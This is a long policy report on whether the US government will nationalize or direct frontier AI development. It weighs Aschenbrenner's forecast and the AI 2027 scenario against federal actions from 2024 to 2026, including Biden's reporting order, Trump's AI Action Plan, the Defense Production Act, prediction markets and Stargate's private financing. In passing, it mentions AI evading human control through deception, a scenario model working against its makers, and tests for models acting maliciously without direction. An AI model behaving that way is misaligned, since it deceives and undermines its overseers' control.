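# Private-led US AI policy, 2024 to 2026, and the forecast of nationalization

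## The forecast of a government AGI project and what it predicts

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others (the frontier developers) raise most of their own money, choose what to research and sell their models. Several of them want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary by author. Since 2024, some forecasters have argued that the federal government will take over the companies' work, or merge it into one national project, by about 2027 or 2028.

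The rival expectation is that the country keeps a private-led strategy, in which companies own, finance and direct AI development while government removes obstacles, buys products and sets limited conditions. Federal policy from 2024 to December 2026 provides considerable evidence about which of the two is happening. But a forecast can be proven wrong only if it includes dates and defines the predicted event, and the best-known forecast of a government AGI project is more specific about the dates than the definition.

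### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner used to work on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI smarter than themselves. On 4 June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript about the approach of AGI. Its chapter on the state, *IV. The Project*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by "27/28", but later says the project will be under way by "late 26/27/28". On a generous reading, the forecast has until 31 December 2028 to come true. Aschenbrenner insists that he is describing what he thinks will happen, whether or not anyone likes it.

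In his account, alarm moves the government to act. Through 2025 and 2026, AI makes jumps that are hard to ignore and earns the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. A frightening demonstration follows, such as a model that helps a novice make a bioweapon or hacks critical systems on its own. The discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading laboratories may add to the alarm. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns "somber", and people in the Pentagon and in closed congressional briefings start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, like the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Soon the companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure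 site.

Aschenbrenner thinks the state would have to run the project mainly for security reasons. He doubts that any private company could withstand an all-out Chinese espionage effort, so he expects that China would steal the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. He thinks this reason is nearly sufficient by itself. He also argues that a chief executive should not control an AI able to overturn the military balance, just as one should not control a nuclear arsenal. On safety, he expects a year of life-or-death decisions based on ambiguous data, made too fast for ordinary regulation. Competing firms would race during that year, he argues, while a single project could slow down. Finally, he thinks only a government could assemble an alliance of democracies and enforce a ban on the spread of the technology.

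These are mostly reasons why the government *should* step in. The prediction that it *will* also depends on officials seeing the matter as he does, and he uses historical examples to argue that they will. In early 2020, American politicians went from dismissing Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. The atomic bomb took longer. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began only in December 1941. The government eventually acted in both cases, and the chapter does not count the cases in which it was warned and did not act.

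The analogy also makes the forecast hard to test. If the government does little until it suddenly acts, then a quiet 2025 is what Aschenbrenner expected, and even a fairly quiet 2026 would be only weak evidence against him. The forecast also depends on his timeline for AGI. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected within two months that the case for AGI's imminence rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If AGI comes late, the government project could come late too, so a missed date might not refute his theory of how governments behave.

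### Does a contract count?

By Aschenbrenner's own description, a government contract with private companies could count as the project he forecasts. He writes that the project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", though it might. He expects a smoother arrangement, like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government. In a footnote, he calls his main version of the project "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction.

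The Boeing comparison leaves unclear how much government control the forecast requires, though. Shareholders own Boeing, its managers run it, and it sells airliners to any buyer, so the comparison alone could suggest that a large Pentagon order for AI would fulfil the forecast. The rest of the chapter rules out that reading, because it puts the government "at the helm" and makes the work in effect a project of the national security state. A contract or joint venture therefore counts if it lets the government direct the work, but a purchase of the finished product does not.

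Other writers define a government AGI project in about the same way. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes AGI development in a single project under direct government control, and notes that the state could achieve this by monopolizing computing resources, which would in effect ban large training runs elsewhere without the government buying any company. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three routes to a US national project: nationalizing the developers, starting a separate government effort, or forming a public-private partnership.

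In a *government AGI project*, the federal government directs the building of AGI, whether it owns the developers or works through contractors. Such a project can exist without *nationalization*, which means that the state takes ownership of a company, or control so complete that its owners no longer direct it.

Four questions are enough to place most arrangements. Who owns the developer? Who pays? Who directs the research? Who decides on release? Suppose three invented companies, each with a model near the frontier:

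| | Supplier | Tightly directed contractor | State-owned laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arrangement | Sells the Pentagon a finished model; 2% of its revenue is federal | Trains a model to federal order under a contract covering its costs | A former private company that the government has bought outright |
| Who owns it? | Shareholders | Shareholders | The government |
| Who pays? | Investors and customers | Mostly the government | The government |
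| Who directs the research? | Management | A federal office, which starts and stops training | Federal appointees |
| Who decides on release? | Management | The government | The government |
| Government AGI project? | No | Yes | Yes, if it is building AGI |
| Nationalization? | No | Not while the owners still direct the rest of the company | Yes |

People disagree about whether the middle case, a private lab working as a government contractor, counts as nationalization. The lab's ownership would not change, but the government would control its training runs. Control of the training runs is a better test of Aschenbrenner's forecast than ownership.

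Some cases fall between the columns. A government that can block a model's release, but neither pays for the research nor directs it, has taken over one of the four decisions. That is a real loss of private control, but still far from a government project. Loose definitions blur this distinction. On the betting site Manifold, the question *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has a demanding test for total nationalization, with signs such as staff becoming federal employees and the government owning and classifying research. Its test for "soft" nationalization is much easier to pass, and permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority count towards meeting it.

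### The state in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario based on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American AI field. The government gets involved later and more hesitantly than in Aschenbrenner's chapter, and does so through contracts.

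In late 2026 the Defense Department quietly increases its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, though procurement rules slow the process. In February 2027 the company shows officials a model that is nearly as good as the best human hackers. A staffer drafts a memo with options up to full nationalization. The president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, warn against destroying a company that produces so much value, and the president settles for extra security requirements in the contract. China steals the model anyway. The White House then places military and intelligence personnel on the company's security team, and by May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models.

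By August 2027 officials have a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to serve national defence. Under the plan, they would take the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. In October, after a whistleblower reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers, the government expands the contract again and sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives, who manage the company together. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but decides against it when employees protest.

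The scenario splits into two endings. In the slower and safer one, *AI 2027* merges the rivals into OpenBrain, and the committee grows to five to ten executives and as many officials, including the president. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes the passage in which the president uses the 1950 law to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies. The critic finds this suspiciously convenient for OpenBrain, which gets its competitors' staff and hardware by government order. That point about motive is fair, and it weakens the picture of a state imposing itself on unwilling firms. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes that the seizure would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other chief executives resisted, so the story has them cooperate in return for a place in the new structure.

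By the four questions, OpenBrain in October 2027 is on the border of a government AGI project and well short of nationalization. Its owners are private and so is most of its money, but the company and the state share control over research and release decisions. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he and his colleagues do not predict full nationalization and expect the companies to end up in the same category as uranium miners.

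Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 for the title of *AI 2027* because it was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates at publication ran from 2028 to 2035. They warn that their guesses become much less grounded after 2026, when most of the scenario's government action takes place.

### A probability from eleven people

Aschenbrenner offers no odds, and *AI 2027* describes a single scenario. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, tried to estimate the odds. Its report, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, reports the results of a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy. The specialists had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and two large AI companies.

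The organisers used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which is similar to the Delphi method but does not push people towards a consensus. Participants first wrote down their forecasts and reasons alone. They then shared these under pseudonyms, looked at data on 35 earlier American innovations, debated the questions, and forecast again. The headline figures are simple averages of the final forecasts.

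"AGI" was too vague a term to forecast, so the question was about "AIR-10", an AI system that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks with no AI newer than 2022 and other teams one week with the system, then having judges compare the work without knowing which teams used the system. AIR-10 is close to Aschenbrenner's own idea of AGI, which compresses a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year.

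The organisers counted a project as government-led only if the government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, acquires the finished model, and decides how to use its copy. A private training run that the president gets daily reports on and can halt does not qualify, because the government never acquires the model. A law that makes companies hand over a copy of certain finished models does not make their projects government-led either. Ownership and payment do not matter, so a project run by a tightly directed contractor would qualify.

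On that definition, participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34%, assuming that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. The policy specialists gave a higher estimate (40%) than the forecasters (28%). Participants also gave 90% intervals for the probability that an ideal forecaster with all the available information would assign, and these ran from 11% to 61% on average.

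Most of the 34% went to arrangements that leave the companies intact. Participants gave 14% to a government-led consortium of laboratories and 9% to a single willing contractor. They gave 4% to a government laboratory, 4% to nationalization partway through the work, and 3% to legal compulsion of a private company. If there was a project, they gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it, rather than a civilian department such as Energy. Multiplying the two averages gives a probability of roughly 16% for a project under military or intelligence control.

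The historical data suggested a higher figure. The government had led 78% of the very large projects in the set and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of past AI advances. Weighting all the classes equally gave 59%. Eight of the eleven participants said these figures raised their estimates slightly, and their first answers closely predicted their last ones. Several thought the government would prefer a supporting role, or would acquire the system only after a company had built it.

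Four of them gave a reason that conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. They argued that AIR-10 might arrive within a few years and that a slow government would not have a project ready in time. Aschenbrenner thinks rapid progress will force the state to act, whereas they thought it would let the companies finish first. Much of the disagreement about nationalization is over which of these effects is stronger.

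The 34% is therefore a poor estimate of the odds of a takeover by 2028. It covers the period to 2035, and a federal project that started in 2028 would count as a "no" if a private firm reached AGI first. Just eleven people took part, and the organisers could cite only two studies on how accurate such methods are over many years. The exercise does show that informed people, asked carefully, thought a government-led project quite possible but on average less likely than not.

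### What the markets said

Questions on public forecasting sites are looser and have nearer deadlines. On 18 March 2026, traders on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, put a 37% chance on the US government taking "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*. Octagon AI later recorded 40%, after a week in April when the price fell nine points and recovered two days later. Only 419 contracts had been traded, so a single trader could have moved the price.

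Forecasters on Metaculus, who compete on accuracy, thought a takeover less likely. In November 2025, 82 of them gave a 20% chance on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), which had a deadline one year earlier than Kalshi's. The question sets a low bar because it covers "any company or project", so the seizure of one small contractor might settle it while the frontier developers carried on as before. Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) gave a government group a 15% chance in July 2025, against 76% for a for-profit company.

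Metaculus' question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* comes close to Aschenbrenner's own. In December 2024 the median answer was May 2028, inside his window, but the middle half of the forecasts ranged from October 2025 to December 2038. A tiny play-money market on Manifold, *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, stood at 14% in April 2026. Federal power to override the company's leadership on model deployment would be enough for a yes. None of these forecasts is later than spring 2026, and none is nearly as certain as Aschenbrenner's.

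### What should be visible, and when

The forecast predicts almost no government action in 2025, so deregulation or inaction that year is only weak evidence against it. As of December 2026, the forecast's second date is very close, but the prediction for that date is more about a change of mood than a change of control. The forecast predicts the most by the end of 2028. Missing that date would count more against Aschenbrenner than against Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose median estimates allowed for AGI to arrive later.

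| By the end of | Aschenbrenner's forecast | The *AI 2027* scenario | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Startling gains in capability; a government still slow to react | Companies build and release models without federal direction | Very little that the government did or failed to do |
| 2026 | Growing alarm in Washington and serious talk of an AGI Manhattan Project; on the earliest reading, a project starting | Larger Pentagon contracts with the leading developer, which still runs its own research | Officials who treat frontier AI as an ordinary industry |
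| 2028 | The government directs a merged or joint effort, with vast appropriations and the core researchers at a secure site | Officials and executives have managed the leading developer together since October 2027; private owners remain | Companies that still start and stop their own training runs and decide on release themselves |

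## Federal deregulation from the Biden order to the AI Action Plan

In 2024 the federal government's only binding power aimed specifically at frontier developers was the power to demand information. President Joe Biden created it on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, and six months later his administration published a plan to remove other rules that might slow AI companies down. These steps suggest that Washington means to leave AI in private hands, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much power there was to give up and which powers the government kept.

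### What Biden's order required

Section 4.2 of the order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was developing or intended to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, say who held the model weights and how those weights were protected, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

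The order defined these models partly by what they could do. A model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. A company can't know all that before it trains the model, so the order also set a threshold that anyone could calculate in advance. Until Commerce set a better one, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations, though in practice it would take considerably longer.

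Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies likely to exceed these thresholds on 26 January 2024, and that September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The rule was meant for the next generation of models, and the bureau noted that the training threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

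Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter about any qualifying training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if the rule covered 15 companies. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the proposal never became a final rule.

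The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act for its legal authority. One section allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to "compel" developers to report safety test results, as the law firm Mintz recorded in *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024). Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, for a separate part of the order about foreigners who rent American cloud computing to train large models. He notified Congress in *House Document 118-75* (2023).

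The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, objected that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act. It argued that the Act exists to boost production, build stockpiles and give the government priority in buying tangible goods, and that a demand for safety disclosures has little to do with any of these. The objection is weaker against the January survey, because the Act expressly allows studies of industry. It is stronger against an open-ended duty to report every quarter, which looks more like regulation than a study. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

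Nothing in section 4.2 let the government stop a training run or block a release. The companies kept control on all four control questions, since they still owned themselves, raised their own money, directed their own research and chose when to release. But the bureau's reasons for wanting the information went further than these powers. It wrote that the government must be ready to make sure that defence manufacturers can get these models, and that the reports would help it decide whether to stimulate development or support particular kinds of model. Before a takeover, officials would need to know who is training what, on which clusters and behind what security. They would need the same information for ordinary safety regulation, so the reporting requirement is poor evidence that anyone was planning a takeover.

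### The 2024 security memorandum

On 24 October 2024, a year after the order, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25. It covers the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies, so if Biden's policy had included a government AGI project, it would most likely have appeared there.

Biden's memorandum opens by recalling that national security agencies pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. The recent shift in AI, however, happened "mostly outside of Government", and private companies hold much of the computing power and expertise. Aschenbrenner concludes from the same fact that the state will have to take charge, whereas Biden concluded that it should help the companies stay ahead. Biden told agencies to bring in skilled foreign researchers faster, streamline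 permits for data centres and power lines, and help protect the industry from foreign spies. The memorandum warns that rival countries may soon spend more on research than American developers can match, but it proposes supportive policy as the remedy.

Safety testing under the memorandum was voluntary. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute was to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or build other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks. If the institute found that a model could seriously harm the public, it would tell the developer and recommend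 a fix, but the developer could still release the model.

The memorandum has a classified annex, however, which could contain secret plans for an emergency. Biden also told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider frontier AI when they planned computing facilities, and he ordered a pilot project on training at frontier scale. That would have given the government some capacity of its own, but a pilot project is far smaller than the trillion-dollar effort Aschenbrenner describes.

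Other officials also assumed that private companies would build AI. In his January 2025 order on data centres (govinfo), Biden cited the need for "enormous private-sector investments". A House task force led by a Republican and a Democrat had published 89 recommendations in December 2024, and the House Science Committee (2026) later found that many of them matched Trump's plan. Private development was already the policy of both parties when Trump took office, and deregulation changed the conditions attached to it.

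### Three weeks in early 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, along with many of Biden's other actions, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. Officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever conflicted with the new aim, and write an action plan within 180 days.

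Vice President JD Vance explained the administration's thinking to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, saying he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. He argued that too much regulation could kill a young industry just as it was taking off, and that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should wonder whether the rules would mainly protect those companies from competitors. He also promised to guard American AI and chips against theft and misuse. Vance therefore rejected safety as a reason for state involvement but kept security against foreign rivals, the reason Aschenbrenner emphasizes most.

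Trump ended the reporting duty on his first day by revoking Biden's executive order. Biden's security memorandum lasted into 2026, when Trump replaced it with his own, NSPM-11, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. The Defense Production Act did not change, because an executive order is a president's instruction to agencies, and revoking it does not alter a law passed by Congress.

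### What the Action Plan deregulates

The White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The introduction, which Chiang reproduces, cites both the January order and the Paris speech. Three officials signed the Plan: the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio as national security adviser. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It is usually described as containing more than 90 actions, but the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counts 103, presumably because some items contain several instructions. The actions are all recommendations to federal agencies and do not bind companies.

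The Plan's first pillar opens with "red tape". The White House science office was to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI. The budget office was to work with every agency to find such rules and revise or repeal them. It was also to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, got the most aggressive instruction. The Plan calls for a review of every investigation the commission began under Biden, to make sure none rests on a theory of liability that "unduly" burdens AI innovation. The commission's final orders and settlements were also to be reviewed, and any that unduly burden AI innovation changed or set aside.

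Most of the remaining deregulation concerned data centres and chip factories. Agencies were to exempt ordinary data-centre work from environmental review, speed up data-centre permits and loosen requirements under the clean air and clean water laws. For chip factories, the Commerce Department was to drop policy conditions it considered unrelated to making chips. Little was left to repeal on frontier training, because the only binding duty had ended in January.

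The Plan's most telling passage on control is in its section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It states that the decision whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". In July 2025, this was the administration's answer to one of the four control questions, but it did not last intact. A year later, Emma Whitford and Bradley Dress of the regulatory news service MLex (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had "veered" from the Plan.

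Trump signed three executive orders on the same day. One sped up permits for data centres and opened federal land to them. Another told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. This order applies only to government purchases, but a company that sells the same model to all its customers may find it easier to change it for everyone. The third created a programme to export American AI in complete packages of chips, models and applications. The law firm Akin Gump explains in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* that industry groups propose the packages and the government supports the chosen ones with loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance. An expert quoted by CNAS (2025), a defence think tank, pointed out that it is awkward to announce a drive for "dominance" while asking allies to depend on American technology.

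### Where the Plan extends the state's reach

The Plan's section on the Pentagon recommends agreements with cloud providers and other owners of computing infrastructure that would "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". In a major war, the military would get first use of the machines that train and run frontier models. Defense One (2025) reported this as a grant of priority access, but the Plan only recommends that the Pentagon seek agreements, which the companies would have to sign. Even so, it is a plan for the state to take over a key input of private AI development at short notice.

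The Plan also calls for new technical standards for secure military and intelligence data centres, which should be able to withstand attack by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", and for wider use of classified computing. These centres resemble the secure site in Aschenbrenner's forecast but have a different purpose. The Plan calls for them because agencies will run AI on their most sensitive data, and it does not propose moving the companies' own training runs there. To improve security at the companies, it recommends that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies work with developers against hackers and disloyal insiders.

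The Plan also gives the government a bigger role in testing. The administration had already renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), while keeping most of its work. The Plan makes CAISI the lead agency for judging, "in partnership with" the developers, whether frontier models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It gives CAISI no power to demand a model or hold back a release, so the agency's powers are about the same as its predecessor's under Biden's 2024 memorandum.

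The Plan also calls for the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. The Commerce Department would write new export controls on parts for chipmaking machines and look into features that reveal where advanced chips are. The Plan even recommends using the Defense Production Act as one of several ways to fund new manufacturing technology.

All this fits a private-led strategy, as long as the limits on the companies stay few and specific. It also fits the early part of *AI 2027*, before officials take a share of control, so the Plan isn't evidence for one over the other.

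### What agencies had done by late 2026

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the Plan's recommendations against public evidence as of 27 August 2026. Agencies had completed seven and partly carried out 54, and nine more were in progress. The report could not verify any progress on the other 33. For a recommendation to count as completed, an agency only had to publish the document or launch the programme that the Plan asked for. The report found much less evidence of money spent, power delivered or workers trained.

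| What the Plan asked for | What agencies had done | What the audit could not find |
|---|---|---|
| A review of rules that hinder AI | Asked the public for comments in September 2025 | Any named federal rule repealed as a result |
| Faster permits for data centres | Put the first two projects on the fast track and selected federal sites | Finished centres, delivered power or shorter waiting times |
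| Export packages of American AI | Received 78 applications | Named packages or financing for them |
| A financial market in computing power | Nothing federal, though private firms had begun to build one | A market where buyers can trade compute now or for later delivery |
| Evaluation of frontier models | Published evaluations of three Chinese models, one of them jointly with the UK | Evidence that agencies use the findings |
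| Secure computing for defence and intelligence | Drafted a security standard and opened a cloud for secret nuclear data | Figures on use or performance |

The federal government has thus announced more deregulation than it has carried out. The audit describes a review of regulations that began with a request for comments, but it names no federal AI rule that the review ended. Meanwhile, the government has been actively buying commercial AI, which agencies can now get through a common set of purchasing agreements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

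The numbers may understate progress on the national security part of the Plan, because agencies have reasons not to publish that work. According to the audit, the strongest public evidence of this progress is two presidential memoranda and CAISI's evaluations. In NSPM-11, Trump gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap that includes high-security AI computing facilities and a dedicated test range, and he gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to speed up their purchases of advanced models. The March 2026 National Cyber Strategy also called for "unprecedented coordination" between government and business, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The audit mentions no signed agreement that gives the Pentagon emergency access to compute.

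The audit names three evaluations, all of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3). They show how close China's models are to American ones. To decide which American models reach the public, the US government would need to test those models before release and be able to act on the results.

### The powers that deregulation left alone

Trump's choices in 2025 show a preference for private-led AI. He could have kept the reporting duty, which was a light burden on the companies, or turned it into a licence. Instead he removed it, and his officials wrote that release was up to developers. A president preparing to take over the industry would have had some reason to keep a law that required companies to report where their large clusters were.

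Whether he *could* still take control depends more on the Defense Production Act than on the order that briefly used it. Congress passed the Act in September 1950 for the Korean War. It originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages and labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The president can still put government orders ahead of other customers', allocate materials, services and facilities, finance production and demand information. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), which favours a publicly owned cloud, argued that a president could use these powers to buy AI chips ahead of private buyers and pay for them from the Act's own fund.

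A president could therefore probably use the Act to claim chips or data-centre capacity in an emergency, whether or not the Pentagon had signed the agreements that the Action Plan recommends. He could not simply use it to seize OpenAI. The emergency plan in *AI 2027* would need a broad reading of the power to allocate facilities, and the companies that lost capacity would have good grounds to sue.

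The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025. That December Congress extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would add five years. A few provisions never expire, including one that gives competing companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement with the government. That defence could be useful if the laboratories merge their work more or less willingly, as Aschenbrenner expects.

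Presidents of both parties readily use the Defense Production Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls it a "general-purpose tool" of presidential intervention in the economy and says its definition of national defence keeps growing. Trump invoked it on 22 October 2026 to expand oil production and refining, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). This was three weeks after the September deadline, so his administration clearly regarded the powers as available. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money from the Act going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. An administration that dislikes regulation can still intervene heavily in an industry it considers vital.

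That makes deregulation weaker evidence that the federal government will not take control. Aschenbrenner expects light regulation to come before a sudden takeover, and a frightened government without milder tools might use a harsher one. But the loss of the reporting duty makes a takeover harder, since officials who know less about training runs are less able to direct them. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

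A president can reverse Trump's January 2025 revocation of Biden's order with a signature. A law barring the president from using emergency powers on AI developers would have been more telling, because reversing it would have taken another law. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier models that repeats some of the tasks in Biden's, though it keeps federal oversight voluntary. The Bureau of Industry and Security also still runs surveys. In November 2026 it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 organisations involved in 3D printing, which Newsroom America lists under the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps the Act in force, a president could tell the bureau to send AI developers another questionnaire like the one they received in January 2024.

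## Private finance for computing and the Stargate venture

Frontier models need so much compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that whoever pays for it could reasonably expect to direct the work. Aschenbrenner thinks Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for it. By December 2026 Congress had made no such appropriation, and private investors, lenders and customers were covering nearly all of the cost. The federal government contributed land, permits, tax relief and publicity. Most of the publicity went to Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI.

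### A private company launched at the White House

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. He appeared with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Trump called it the largest AI infrastructure project in history and said he would use emergency declarations to speed it up, especially its power supply. Several newspapers compared it to the Manhattan Project.

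The government neither started Stargate nor paid for it, so the comparison is misleading. The Washington Post reported that week that the companies had been working on the deal for months before Trump won the election. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately, and mentions no public money. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. The other two shareholders were Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, the only government with a stake in the venture.

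According to The Information, a technology news site, SoftBank and OpenAI each committed $19 billion for 40% of Stargate, while Oracle and MGX each put in about $7 billion. The total of $52 billion was about half of the first $100 billion and a tenth of the full $500 billion target. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that the rest would come from outside investors and from loans that SoftBank would arrange. Within days of the announcement, Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, said the partners did not have the money, which OpenAI's Sam Altman denied.

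### Leases in place of a joint venture

A year after its announcement, the joint venture had no staff and was developing no data centres, according to The Information's reporting, cited in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had spent months arguing over who would control the sites. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the venture in favour of separate deals with Oracle and others. OpenAI now calls Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. Musk was therefore largely right about the company, but the data centres went ahead with funding from others.

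Crusoe, which builds data centres, and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a company just to own Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas. That company borrowed close to $10 billion, most of it from JPMorgan. Siegler, who writes the newsletter Spyglass, quotes figures of $9.6 billion in loans and about $5 billion in cash from Crusoe and Blue Owl, roughly a third of the total. Oracle rents the buildings for 17 years, fills them with Nvidia chips that it owns, and supplies the computing power to OpenAI. If Oracle stopped paying rent, JPMorgan could take the land and the buildings but could not pursue Crusoe or Blue Owl for the rest of the debt.

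OpenAI therefore uses Abilene without owning the site or owing the bank anything. By November 2025, other firms had borrowed, or were about to borrow, almost $100 billion on the strength of OpenAI's business, according to a Financial Times analysis in The Irish Times, *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed $30 billion, Blue Owl and Crusoe had borrowed $28 billion, and another $38 billion was still under negotiation (Fortune, 2025). A senior OpenAI executive described the strategy as using "other people's balance sheets". OpenAI had not drawn on its own $4 billion bank credit line.

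One risk is that OpenAI cannot pay for the computing power it has agreed to buy. In 2025 it signed deals worth $1.4 trillion over about eight years, when it expected revenue of $20 billion for that year. HSBC calculated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion even if its revenue passed $200 billion by 2030. Revenue has since grown quickly, to about $50 billion a year in late November 2026 according to the Wall Street Journal, but it is still small compared with the commitments.

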